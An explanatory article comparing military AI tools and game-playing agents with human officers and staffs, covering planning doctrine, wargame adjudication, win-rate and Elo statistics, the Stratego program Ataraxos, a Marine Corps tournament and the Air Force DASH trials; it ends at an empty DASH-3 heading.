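# Comparing Military AI With Elite Human Staffs: What Counts as Better Strategic Decisions, and Who Judges

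## Staffs, plans, wargames and referees

Armed forces have begun to test AI systems against trained officers at planning and wargaming. In a simple test, the software and a group of officers receive the same problem. For example, an enemy brigade holds the far bank of a river, and a commander with a fixed number of battalions, aircraft and fuel trucks wants to take the town behind it within three days. The software and the officers each write a plan, or each play the problem out against an opponent, and then someone has to judge which did better. Most of the difficulty is in that judgment, because "better" may mean winning more often, writing a sounder plan, or taking the town in a way that does more to achieve the aims of the war. A system can do better than the officers by one of these measures and worse by another.

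### What a staff does

A staff is the group of officers who gather information, prepare plans and coordinate their execution for a commander. According to an essay on AI in headquarters in the defence-policy magazine War on the Rocks, commanders need a staff because no single person can absorb the intelligence, the state of friendly forces, the terrain and the supply situation while continuing to make decisions. Armies therefore divide the work among sections. One follows the enemy, another follows supply, and each keeps a running estimate, an up-to-date judgement of what its part of the situation permits. For the river crossing, the supply section's estimate might be that there is only enough fuel for two days of fighting.

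The essay cites an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without what they need to decide, because their staffs show them raw data instead of a conclusion. In a trial, an AI system competes with real staffs like these, not with the ones described in manuals.

Planning starts with an order from a higher headquarters. In the Marine Corps version, described in the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, the commander and staff first frame the problem by describing the present situation and the one they want. This step produces an approved mission statement, guidance for the planners and the commander's intent, which is a short statement of the operation's purpose and how things should stand when it ends. If a bridge collapses, a company commander who knows the intent can work out what to do without asking.

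The staff develops courses of action only after this. A course of action (COA) is a candidate plan for the mission, and the commander normally sees more than one. For a river crossing, the options might be to cross at the ford by night, to feint at the ford and cross at a damaged bridge twelve kilometres south, or to land infantry by helicopter behind the town and leave the river alone until they are in place. A handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned describes staff members seeking information in their own fields throughout, assessing how it affects the courses of action, and building it into their recommendations. It also warns that errors early in the process cause more and more trouble as planning goes on. If the organisers of an AI trial give the software a tidy problem that people have already framed (in one Air Force planning trial, the vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand),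 they leave out the stage at which a staff's errors can do the most harm.

Next the staff plays each course of action through against likely enemy ones. Under Sri Lanka Navy doctrine, which follows a sequence many armed forces share, planners look for strengths, weaknesses and risks, and for points where the plan may need an alternative branch. They then compare the surviving options against set criteria, such as speed or expected losses. The commander picks one, merges two, or tells the staff to keep working. The commander also decides how much risk to accept, so the staff produces a set of options with a recommendation. "AI against a staff" may therefore describe two different trials, one comparing sets of options before a commander has chosen and the other comparing results afterward.

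Staff work continues after the commander chooses a plan. The US Army's *ADP 5-0* (2012), since replaced by a newer edition, lists planning, preparing, executing and continuously assessing as the activities that commanders carry out with their staffs' support, so software that writes a plan in a minute has done only part of the planning.

### Wargames and their referees

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players' decisions shape what happens, without real forces in action. Appleget, Kline and Burks complain that too many people in the US Defense Department take wargames to be computer combat simulations. They counter with the definition in American joint doctrine, under which "people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". A program that simulates a battle and reports the losses doesn't meet this definition, because nobody makes decisions during it. Taken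 literally, the definition also excludes a match between two AI systems scored by a computer.

The word "wargame" covers two different activities. One is the staff's own test of a course of action, in which officers stand around a map and one of them plays the enemy. The friendly side moves, the enemy responds, and the friendly side responds in turn, a sequence known as action, reaction, counteraction. The other is a contest between teams, by convention Blue for one's own side and Red for the enemy, each with its own aims and an incomplete view of what the other is doing.

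Games also differ in purpose. An essay on the site of CIMSEC, a maritime-security group, lists educational, experiential and analytic games. The main result of an educational or experiential game is what the players learn, and usually there is no other. The score is a by-product, and citing it later as evidence about AI puts it to a use the designers may never have intended.

Every wargame needs an adjudicator to rule on what each move achieves. The adjudicator may be a person, a rulebook, a computer model or, more recently, an AI system. In *Accelerating Decision-Making*, published in Small Wars Journal, an instructor and two students at the US Army's Command and General Staff College describe using a language model as the adjudicator. Its rulings changed when they changed the assumptions about air and artillery support.

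Rigid adjudication means ruling by fixed rules. In semi-rigid adjudication, a referee may adjust the result the rules produce, and in free adjudication the referee relies on their own judgement. The three methods can give very different results for the same move, such as a hypothetical one in which Blue sends a battalion across a river at night against a Red company.

- **Rigid.** The rulebook gives Blue nine strength points and Red three, so Blue attacks at three to one. At those odds Blue rolls a die. A five or six puts the battalion across, a three or four gives it a foothold at the cost of a third of its strength, and anything lower means that Red throws it back. A river takes one off the roll. Blue rolls a three, which becomes a two, and the attack fails.
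- **Semi-rigid.** Blue rolls the same three. The referee remembers that Red moved its mortars south last turn, which the table takes no account of, and she waives the river penalty. The roll stays at three and Blue has its foothold.
- **Free.** Nobody rolls. The referee, a retired engineer, asks how many boats Blue has, thinks about the answer, and rules that the battalion gets across with light losses, but at noon instead of dawn and in full view of Red.

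The same order from one player has produced a defeat, a partial success with heavy losses and a late success. If an AI system had given that order, its record would depend as much on the referee as on the order. Fixed rules make a game repeatable, which matters for counting wins, and a computer can apply them thousands of times. But nothing outside the tables can affect the result. A free referee can consider anything, though another referee might rule differently. A language model that reads doctrinal tables and then writes a verdict is probably closer to a free referee, since nothing ensures that it applies the tables the same way each time.

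### Tactical, operational, strategic

Soldiers also sort decisions by level. The tactical level concerns fighting engagements, such as getting the battalion over the river. The operational level links engagements into campaigns. A commander at this level might decide whether to cross at all, if the main use of a crossing is to pin Red's reserve while another force lands on the coast. At the strategic level, governments and their commands use force for political ends, so they must consider whether losing the town will lead Red's government to negotiate or its ally to enter the war. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the level above, since a battalion can cross the river skilfully in a campaign that would have gone better without the crossing.

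The upper levels have their own doctrine and wargames. The Simons Center's *Joint Publication 5-0 updated* describes the main American manual on joint planning as covering planning at the strategic and operational levels and how strategic direction is developed and implemented. The US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015) says the college's strategic games are meant to inform the decisions of the most senior leaders in the Army and across the joint force.

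Reports of AI trials easily mix up levels, partly because "strategic" has several meanings. In game theory, a strategic player takes into account what the opponent will do, so poker is strategic. StarCraft II, a commercial computer game that AI researchers have worked on extensively, is classed as "real-time strategy", though its players mostly gather resources and move units around a map. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reported on a Marine Corps competition whose organisers promise an AI opponent with "advanced strategic-reasoning" techniques. The games involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups. An agent could excel at them and still be no help in deciding whether to send the carriers.

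There is also a practical reason to expect more evidence from the lower levels. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, sorted military wargames by use. Procurement games, at one end of the range, compare a few pieces of equipment under tight control and repeat the scenario many times. Games at the other end have tens to hundreds of participants and cover logistics, diplomacy, access to the theatre and the aftermath as well as combat, and people run them mainly by hand. The study covered only games adjudicated by computer. Software can build up a long record of wins in such games, which mostly leave out diplomacy.

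### Two kinds of AI

The systems in these trials come from two quite separate lines of work.

Game-playing agents learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program plays, receives a score, and adjusts so that the moves that led to good scores become more likely. In self-play, its opponent is a copy or an earlier version of itself, so it can play an enormous number of games without a human. Many agents also use search, which means trying out possible continuations in a copy of the game before each move and picking the move whose continuations turn out best. Goodman and colleagues found that all the most impressive results, in Go, StarCraft II and similar games, depended on learning from a large number of simulated games, and that search needs a fast simulator that the program can copy.

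They also illustrated how much more complex military games are than board games. A Go player can place a stone on at most 361 points. In Command, a commercial simulation of air and naval warfare, they put the number of possible orders at any moment at ten billion or more, and the number of decisions in one game at around 100,000. A common remedy is to give the program ready-made scripts, such as "take cover" or "patrol with active sonar", and let it learn when to use each one. The program then learns orders of magnitude faster but is somewhat less flexible. Cost was another obstacle. They roughly estimated that a single training run of AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, Go and shogi, cost upwards of $250,000, and that the StarCraft work cost several million dollars, including the cost of developers.

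The Marine Corps tournament is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 and uses the professional edition of Command. Its AI opponent comes from the company Strategy Robot. According to the announcement, the agent follows no script and adapts its courses of action during the game.

A large language model learns from text instead. Its developers train it to predict what comes next in a huge body of writing, and then to follow instructions. It can then write a plan, play an enemy general or a foreign minister, or rule on a move. It needs no simulator or score. The team at the Command and General Staff College gave theirs Army manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities, and chose a model that could process a million tokens (word fragments) at once. The Marine Corps tournament also has a language model, in a tool that players can use to discuss their games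 afterwards and look for weaknesses in their decisions.

Game-playing agents and language models fail in different ways. A game-playing agent's skill is limited to what its simulator models, so it cannot account for an allied parliament if the simulator leaves it out. A language model can work with anything a person can describe in words, but it may write a fluent plan that leaves the force without fuel on the second day, so someone has to check. Developers can combine the two kinds of system. Even so, a StarCraft victory is very weak evidence that a chatbot can plan a river crossing, and a well-written plan is little evidence of how its author would perform against a live opponent.

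### "Super Intelligence" in official documents

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order's third section gives the new term the same scope that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The term in American documents from that autumn therefore doesn't imply that a system outperforms anyone.

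Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses humans at practically everything, so President Trump's order that federal agencies replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" is likely to cause confusion, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out. The Marine Corps told its personnel on 23 October to use the new term, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), and in November the Pentagon renamed its AI office but left its programmes unchanged. So when the Marine Corps called its tournament a step towards "integrating Super Intelligence into wargaming", it meant AI. The meaning could still change, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new federal definition, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*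 noted.

### What "better" can mean

The easiest way to compare an AI system with officers is to have both play the same game and count their wins. This measure suits game-playing agents, which need a score to learn from anyway.

A reader can judge a plan's quality before any fighting starts, for example by asking whether the fuel would last, whether the planners allowed for the enemy's most likely reply, and whether the plan serves the commander's intent. Viability, the standard in the Air Force's planning trials, covers only whether a plan could work within such limits. It makes sense to judge the plan separately from the result because a choice that was good given what anyone could know at the time can still turn out badly.

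Plans can also be judged by whether they serve the war's political ends. A plan that takes a town in two days but brings a third country into the war may fail by this measure, even if the referee judged it a success.

Some planners also hold that no win is enough by itself to justify relying on a machine's decisions. A win does not show why the system won, how good its opponents were, or whether it would win again once an enemy had studied how it plays.

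## Winning as the measure

If a program and an officer play the same game and one captures the other's flag, nobody needs a panel of experts to decide who won. The test is also demanding because the opponent is trying to make the plan fail. Fluent writing doesn't help a language model, which may describe a brilliant river crossing and still lose the battalion if the game tracks how many boats it has.

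Results can also show that a move was good even though experts would have rejected it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and one of its moves startled him so much that he left the room. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) reports that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing that move. A panel grading it on the spot would probably have marked it down. The poker program Libratus beat professionals while sometimes betting twenty times the size of the pot, which no coach would have recommended.

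A single win may be luck, but luck tends to even out over many games. If all the members of a panel share a prejudice, however, having them grade more plans won't remove it.

### Learning to win when the pieces are hidden

Commanders rarely know exactly what they are facing, so the most relevant game results come from games with hidden information. In the board game Stratego, each player sets out 40 pieces, including soldiers of various ranks, bombs and a flag, and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces are, but they learn what a piece is only when it fights one of theirs.

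Self-play and search account for most of the recent progress in such games. In self-play, the score that a program learns from can be very sparse. To train an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game, Straka, Lisý and Schmid gave the winner +1 and the loser −1 at the end of each game and nothing in between (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). An untrained agent that moves at random almost never finds the enemy base, so they first placed the two bases two to six steps apart and moved them farther apart as the agent improved.

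A good chess move still works if the opponent expects it, but Stratego depends on hidden information, and a player who always puts the flag in the same corner will soon lose it. Strong play therefore has to be partly random, with weak pieces sometimes advancing as if they were strong. Self-play encourages this because the opponent is a copy of the program and learns to exploit its habits. Straka and colleagues also added a small reward for varying the choice of moves, so that the agent wouldn't settle too early on a narrow style. For actual matches, they used an average of roughly the last thousand versions of the agent, which consistently beat the newest version once training was well under way. They guess that the average retains replies to opponents that the newest version no longer meets.

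Search is harder to adapt. A chess program can copy the board and try out continuations, but in Stratego the opponent's pieces are hidden. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, so the two sides together have more than 10⁶⁶ possible starting positions. Ataraxos, the program that now plays Stratego best, uses a separate neural network to estimate what the hidden pieces are. Before each move, according to Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026), it generates a set of likely arrangements, tries its possible moves in each of them, and then chooses.

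As an example with invented numbers, suppose Ataraxos is considering an attack on an unknown piece and draws 100 arrangements that fit the opponent's behaviour so far. The piece is weaker than the attacker in 70 of them and stronger in 30. Suppose also that the program's chance of winning the game is 60% if it wins the fight, 42% if it loses, and 50% if it leaves the piece alone. Attacking then gives it a 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 42 = 54.6% chance of winning the game, so it attacks. If the opponent then handles the piece as though it were valuable, the piece might be weaker in only 40 arrangements and stronger in 60. Attacking would then give a 49.2% chance, and the program would leave the piece alone, unless its estimate also allowed for a bluff.

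Search of this kind works in other games too. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) report that a program built around it achieved superhuman play in Fog of War chess, in which players can't see the whole board.

### The Stratego match

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, describe their Stratego AI, Ataraxos, as "vastly superhuman". Their main evidence is a 20-game match in July 2025 against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, in which Ataraxos had 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer was a strong choice of opponent. According to the developers' game archive, AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, he has won four world championships and fifteen Dutch titles and has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player.

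The conditions also favoured Niemeijer. Ataraxos played a fixed strategy throughout, and he knew it wouldn't adapt to him. The match lasted three weeks, which gave him time between games to look for weaknesses. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. One person's search over 20 games can't rule out a weakness, but it is a harder test than most human players face.

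Ataraxos also won 39 games and lost 2 against top players at the Stratego world championship, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026). In Barrage, a faster version of the game with fewer pieces, it beat three world champions.

The low cost of training was perhaps the bigger surprise. Training took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, plus four days on another four for the network that estimates the hidden pieces, or about 3,070 processor-hours in total. In that time the program played 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which cites Ars Technica. The developers estimate that the training cost under $8,000 at 2025 rental prices, and that repeating the training of DeepNash, the earlier program from Google's AI laboratory, would cost between $3 million and $4.5 million.

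DeepNash also shows how much the choice of opponents matters. Google DeepMind (2022) declared Stratego "mastered" because the program had reached the top three on Gravon, the largest online site for the game. Sokota and colleagues say that earlier efforts had not produced play at the level of top humans. Ranking high on a website is a different achievement from decisively beating the best living player, though journalists may describe both as beating humans.

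Ataraxos's style of play supports the argument for judging by results, because an instructor might have marked its habits as mistakes. Spider's Web reports that the program uses some popular bluffs less often than people do, takes risks where experienced players usually avoid them, and keeps pieces that people tend to sacrifice early. Gabriele Farina of MIT, one of the developers, said that a person may panic when their most valuable piece is exposed, while the program doesn't overcorrect. But in RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej*, he says that a human must have the final say on a recommendation, and that people must be able to assess the reasons for it before they use such a system.

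### Win rates, Elo and Generals.io

The simplest summary of a match is the win rate. With $W$ wins and $D$ draws in $n$ games, and a draw counted as half a win, it is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{W + D/2}{n}$$

Ataraxos scored 17 out of 20 against Niemeijer, or 85%. A win rate means little without the opponents' names, though, since 85% against beginners is easy to get. The Elo system, which began in chess, deals with this by giving every player a rating. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has $R_B$, A's expected score in a game between them is

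$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the game, A's rating changes by $K(S - E_A)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ is a number that the organisers choose. A player rated 1500 who meets one rated 1600 has an expected score of 0.36. With $K = 20$, a win adds about 13 points and a loss takes away about 7. The formula also works backwards, from an expected score $p$ to a gap in ratings:

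$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 60% score corresponds to an Elo gap of about 70 points, and Ataraxos's 85% to about 300. Elo ratings are relative to a pool of players, so a rating of 2,000 among hobbyists on one website can't be compared with a rating of 2,000 among officers who have never played those hobbyists.

The Generals.io agent has a much longer record than Ataraxos. In Generals.io, each player starts with one base on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, gathers an army, and tries to capture the other's base while seeing only the squares next to their own territory. Both sides move every half second. Straka and colleagues trained the agent for seven days on four processors, then entered it for two months on the public ladder, where the site's software pairs and rates players. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games (82.5%) and ranked first in all ten weekly tables. The leaderboard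 had over 5,000 players, according to an abstract that Straka and Schmid presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026.

The agent won less often against stronger opponents. It won 88% of its games against people whom the site rated below 80, and 70% against those rated 100 and above. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67. "Superhuman" here therefore means better than any person over a long series, though the agent can still lose individual games.

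The agent beat its other leading opponent, shimatetsu, 32–18. If the two were equally good, the agent would do at least that well about 3% of the time, which Straka and colleagues count as significant. A more cautious test, which counts equally lopsided results in either direction, gives about 6.5%. Fifty games were therefore barely enough to show that the agent was the better player, even though it won 64% of them.

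Straka and colleagues also recalculated everyone's Elo rating from the same set of more than 170,000 games, using three values of $K$, a constant the organisers choose. A rating reflects roughly the last $400/K$ games, so a larger $K$ gives more weight to recent results. The agent came first each time, with leads of 154, 137 and 156 points. But the estimated chance that some other player was rated at least as highly rose from 0.3% with $K = 10$ to 6% with $K = 20$ and 25% with $K = 40$.

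### From games to command and control

Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes from results like these that machines can dramatically outperform humans at command and control. Soldiers use that term for roughly how a side takes in information, makes decisions and issues orders. His main examples are machine victories in StarCraft II and Dota 2, a team battle game. In both games, the human and the machine have the same information and the same units, with the same speed and abilities, so any advantage must come from command and control.

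The argument has some merit because games hold constant many things that vary in war, such as the quality of troops and equipment, and so isolate the commander's contribution. But that contribution may not be the part of command that a staff carries out. A division's staff doesn't aim individual shots, whereas a player in a real-time game moves every unit personally, so a program gains from speed and precision as well as judgement. OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 program, waited 200 milliseconds before reacting, to match human reflexes, and still coordinated its attacks more precisely than people could. Scharre himself says that programs in these games relied heavily on small-unit tactics, perhaps at the expense of long-term planning.

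Stratego is better evidence of judgement than games that reward speed, even though it looks less like a battlefield. Players take turns, so speed doesn't help, and they have to make decisions about forces they can't see. Winning can show that a program chooses well under uncertainty, but not that it can run a headquarters, because a single player makes all the decisions and the pieces always obey. In a headquarters, much of the work is getting different sections to agree on what is happening.

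High win rates can also depend on details of the game. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games, but when OpenAI let an audience choose a poor set of characters for it, the program kept using its usual tactics and played badly. Whenever the game's publisher added a character or changed a map, the engineers had to adapt the program by hand. Scharre takes this brittleness seriously and doesn't expect these particular algorithms to carry over to combat.

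A win rate also depends on what counts as a win. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin, so a narrow win counted as much as a large one. The Generals.io agent received +1 for a win whether it had lost ten units or a thousand. Most commanders would care about the difference. A designer can include losses in the score, but then somebody has to decide how many casualties a town is worth, and the result depends on that judgement as well as on the play.

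### A language model in a Chinese wargame

Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent learned their games through enormous amounts of practice. There is much less evidence on how well language models play wargames, as opposed to writing about them. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on MiaoSuan, a Chinese wargaming platform that has hosted tens of thousands of human players and more than 1,000 AI agents. The researchers, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, built an agent around a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The model assessed the situation and chose an approach, and hand-written rules turned that approach into detailed plans.

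The agent played 16 scenarios against two demonstration programs, "red demo" and "blue demo". It won about 41% of the time overall, and its average win rate in individual scenarios ranged from 5% to 65%. Yin and colleagues describe the strategic reasoning of language models as still at an early stage. The human volunteers in their benchmark, some of them instructors in military strategy, answered questions about wargames but never played the agent.

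The averages don't show how much better the agent did against one opponent than the other. It won about 63% of its games against the blue program but only about 19% against the red one, and in six scenarios it never beat red. In one scenario it lost every game against red and won every game against blue, which averages to 50%, the same as for two evenly matched players. That scenario probably favours one side so strongly that whoever commands it wins. A win rate can therefore be read as a sign of skill only if the players have swapped sides.

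These results are from 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, so the numbers are a poor guide to what a current model could do on MiaoSuan. Even newer results would reveal little about how agents compare with officers, because a win over a demonstration program shows only that an agent can beat that program.

### The Mindgame tournament

The Marine Corps tournament against Strategy Robot's agent, called "Mindgame", runs from December 2026 to April 2027 and puts military people directly against the machine. It has two scenarios, a fight between two carrier strike groups and a drone-swarm battle. The reports by Harper and MeriTalk predate the first game, so they describe the tournament's plans but contain no scores.

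Service members, defence civilians, contractors and personnel from allied forces can apply. The organisers prefer people who already know the software, but will consider others willing to learn it. Entrants play individually, so even a clear result would compare the AI with single players, not with a staff.

Under the scoring rule that MeriTalk reports, a player must finish at least five games in each scenario. The organisers average the player's five highest scores in each scenario, then combine the two averages into a final score. Players can face the AI many times, as long as software licences are available.

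That rule rewards playing more games. Suppose a player's scores in one scenario vary randomly, with a normal distribution, a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. (These numbers are invented, and the real scores may look quite different.) Someone who plays exactly five games has to count them all and can expect 50. Someone of the same ability who plays 20 games drops the 15 worst and can expect about 62.

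| Games played | Expected average of the five best |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50 |
| 10 | 57 |
| 20 | 62 |
| 50 | 67 |

Everyone in the table is equally skilled. An officer whose true average is 55, but who has time for only five games, would normally finish well behind an average player who can play all winter. Practice will also raise scores, which is presumably what the organisers want, but you can't tell from the ranking how much of a player's score comes from improvement and how much from extra attempts.

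The rule makes sense for a training event because it encourages people to keep playing and lets them try strange ideas without hurting their standing. It would be misleading as a comparison of people with the AI, because a player who won five games out of 20 against it might be listed with five wins and no losses. When results appear, the record over every completed game will be the figure to look for.

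### How many games it takes

Even a complete record may be too short. Suppose an AI system would beat a certain staff 60% of the time over the long run. That is a real advantage, worth about 70 Elo points, but in a short series it is easy to mistake for luck. The usual standard for a trial has two parts. If the sides are in fact equal, the test should wrongly declare a difference no more than 5% of the time, in either direction. If the true rate is 60%, the test should detect it at least 80% of the time. A standard approximation for the number of games, with $p_0 = 0.5$ for equal sides and $p_1 = 0.6$ for the advantage, is

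$$n = \left( \frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0} \right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% requirement and the 0.84 from the 80% one. The top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39, and dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 194 games. The number of games needed depends heavily on the size of the advantage.

| True win rate | Elo gap | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | about 780 |
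| 60% | 70 | about 194 |
| 70% | 147 | about 47 |
| 80% | 241 | about 20 |

Twenty games were enough to show that Ataraxos was better than its opponent because the gap between them was very large. Leaving out the draws, it won 15 of 16 games, and an equal player would do that well about once in 4,000 matches. The gap between a good planning tool and a good staff might be smaller, and detecting it would take a much longer match.

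A program can play 194 games overnight. Even if a staff planned and played out each operation in three working days, which would be quick, it would need 582 working days, or more than two years. Staff officers usually change posts within a few years, so the people who finished the series might not be the people who began it. The formula also applies only if one game has no effect on the next, but a staff that has fought over the same river thirty times knows the ground and probably its opponent's habits.

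Trials with full staffs will therefore tend to be short, perhaps a handful of games. Even a 5–0 result in five games can't meet the 5% standard, because two equal sides would produce a 5–0 win by either side about 6% of the time.

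## Judging the plan instead of the result

If a staff can play only a handful of games, winning them will rarely show that it makes better decisions. But anyone can read its plan before the first game starts, and there are good reasons to judge the plan.

One reason to judge the plan is that luck affects the result. Suppose one plan for the river crossing would work 70% of the time and another 40%. If an exercise runs each plan once, the better plan succeeds while the worse one fails in only 42% of cases. The two plans get the same result in 46%, and the worse plan comes out ahead in the other 12%. A judge who can see why the worse plan is weak, perhaps because it relies on a bridge that the enemy has had a week to demolish, doesn't need dozens of runs to tell which plan is better.

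Results also exist only for plans that somebody carries out. A commander who receives three courses of action from a staff usually picks one, and nobody finds out how the other two would have worked. The result of the chosen plan depends partly on the battalions, pilots and truck drivers who carry it out. A staff shouldn't lose marks because a driver took a wrong turn, though perhaps it should if the plan left no time for such mistakes.

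Games can also reward plans that would fail outside them. If a simulator ignores bridge weight limits, a plan can succeed by sending tanks across a footbridge, and only a human reader is likely to catch the error. The U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* warns that many simulations can't capture qualitative information about what people on each side see and believe.

### The tests in joint doctrine

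American officers already have standards for judging a plan. The joint planning manual, Joint Publication 5-0, requires a course of action to be adequate, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete. Software can partly check each requirement.

| Test | What it asks | What a computer can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Would the plan accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance? | Whether every stated task has a unit assigned to it | Whether doing those tasks would achieve what the commander wants |
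| Feasible | Can the force do it with the time, space and resources it has? | Fuel, ammunition, distances and timings | Whether the assumptions about the enemy are realistic |
| Acceptable | Is the likely gain worth the cost and risk? | Losses, as a combat model estimates them | How many losses the objective is worth |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ enough from the other options? | Differences in routes, units and timing | Whether they give the commander a real choice |
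| Complete | Does it cover who, what, when, where, why and how? | Missing entries | Whether the entries make sense |

Feasibility is the criterion that computers are best suited to check. If the force crossing the river will burn 30,000 litres of fuel a day for three days, and the trucks can deliver 75,000 litres in total, the plan fails. Software will detect the shortfall faster than a tired supply officer. But the 30,000 litres is an estimate, and it will be too low if the enemy fights harder than the planners expect.

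Acceptability depends most on judgement. A model can estimate that a plan to take a town will result in 200 casualties, but somebody has to decide whether the town is worth that many.

Senior officials later use most of the same tests. According to the U.S. Army War College, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, reviews finished plans for adequacy, feasibility, acceptability, completeness and compliance with policy and joint doctrine. Distinguishability is not on the list, presumably because there is only one plan by then.

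### A viable plan and a good one

Viability is a minimum standard, and several of a commander's options may meet it. The staff then has to compare them. Under the U.S. Army War College handbook, the commander should approve the criteria for comparison before the staff's wargame. Planners often weight the criteria too, and the weights should also be set before the wargame so that nobody can adjust them to favour a particular plan.

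In one of the handbook's methods, a plan scores from 1 to 3 on each criterion, and lower is better. Suppose a night crossing at the ford scores 1 for speed and 3 for casualties, while a helicopter landing behind the town scores 2 for speed and 1 for casualties. If speed counts three times as much as casualties, the ford totals 6 and the helicopters 7, so the staff recommends the ford. If casualties count three times as much as speed, the ford totals 10 and the helicopters 5. Both plans are viable under either set of weights, and the weights themselves can't be calculated.

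According to joint doctrine quoted in the handbook, the comparison of options "should not be turned into a strictly mathematical process". Most importantly, the staff should be able to explain to the commander why it prefers one option, and officers who disagree should be heard at the briefing. A trial that reports only how many plans were viable therefore leaves out the comparison that would show which plan was best.

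### DASH-1 and DASH-2

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials of AI tools in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Most participants were battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, so the trials mostly involved tactical decisions under time pressure rather than campaign planning. Each trial focused on one decision from the Transformational Model, an Air Force framework that divides battle management into separate decisions.

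DASH-1, held in April, focused on working out which actions towards something on the battlefield are possible, permissible and desirable. Four companies and an Air Force team wrote the software tools. American and Canadian battle managers first played a scenario without them, then a similar one with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release, reports that the average decision time fell seven-fold. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. These ranged from striking a target to refuelling friendly aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

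The result is weaker because the battle managers had already practised on one scenario when they received the tools, and the second scenario may have been easier. Having half of them use the tools first would have controlled for the practice effect. The seven-fold figure also compares people who had software with people who didn't, so it isn't evidence that the software plans better than a staff.

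The colonel in charge said machine errors were "on par with human error", but the release contains no error rate for machines or humans. If the two rates were equal, three times as many valid solutions would come with about three times as many wrong ones.

DASH-2, held in the summer, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than people working alone. Its accuracy was "on par with human performance" after two weeks of development. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems within an hour.

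Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the trials, was less enthusiastic. He said that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put the difference in speed at 400-fold. But Claude said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can stop the weapon's sensor from detecting the target. Such mistakes are hard to catch because the rest of the plan looks sensible.

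The official claim and the general's remarks can both be true. If many of the human plans also had faults, software could match people's accuracy and still produce plans that wouldn't work. "On par with human performance" is therefore of little use to a commander who doesn't know how accurate the human plans were, and Henley doesn't say. The closest thing to an error rate is a remark that one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, which means the algorithm in the trial was at 70%. At that rate, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid, and someone would have to find them.

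The 400-fold figure leaves out the time needed to check the plans. If an officer needs one minute to check each of the software's ten plans, the whole job takes a little over ten minutes, or about 61 seconds per plan, compared with 320 seconds for each plan the human staff wrote. That is still about five times faster, which a commander might find very useful.

### DASH-3

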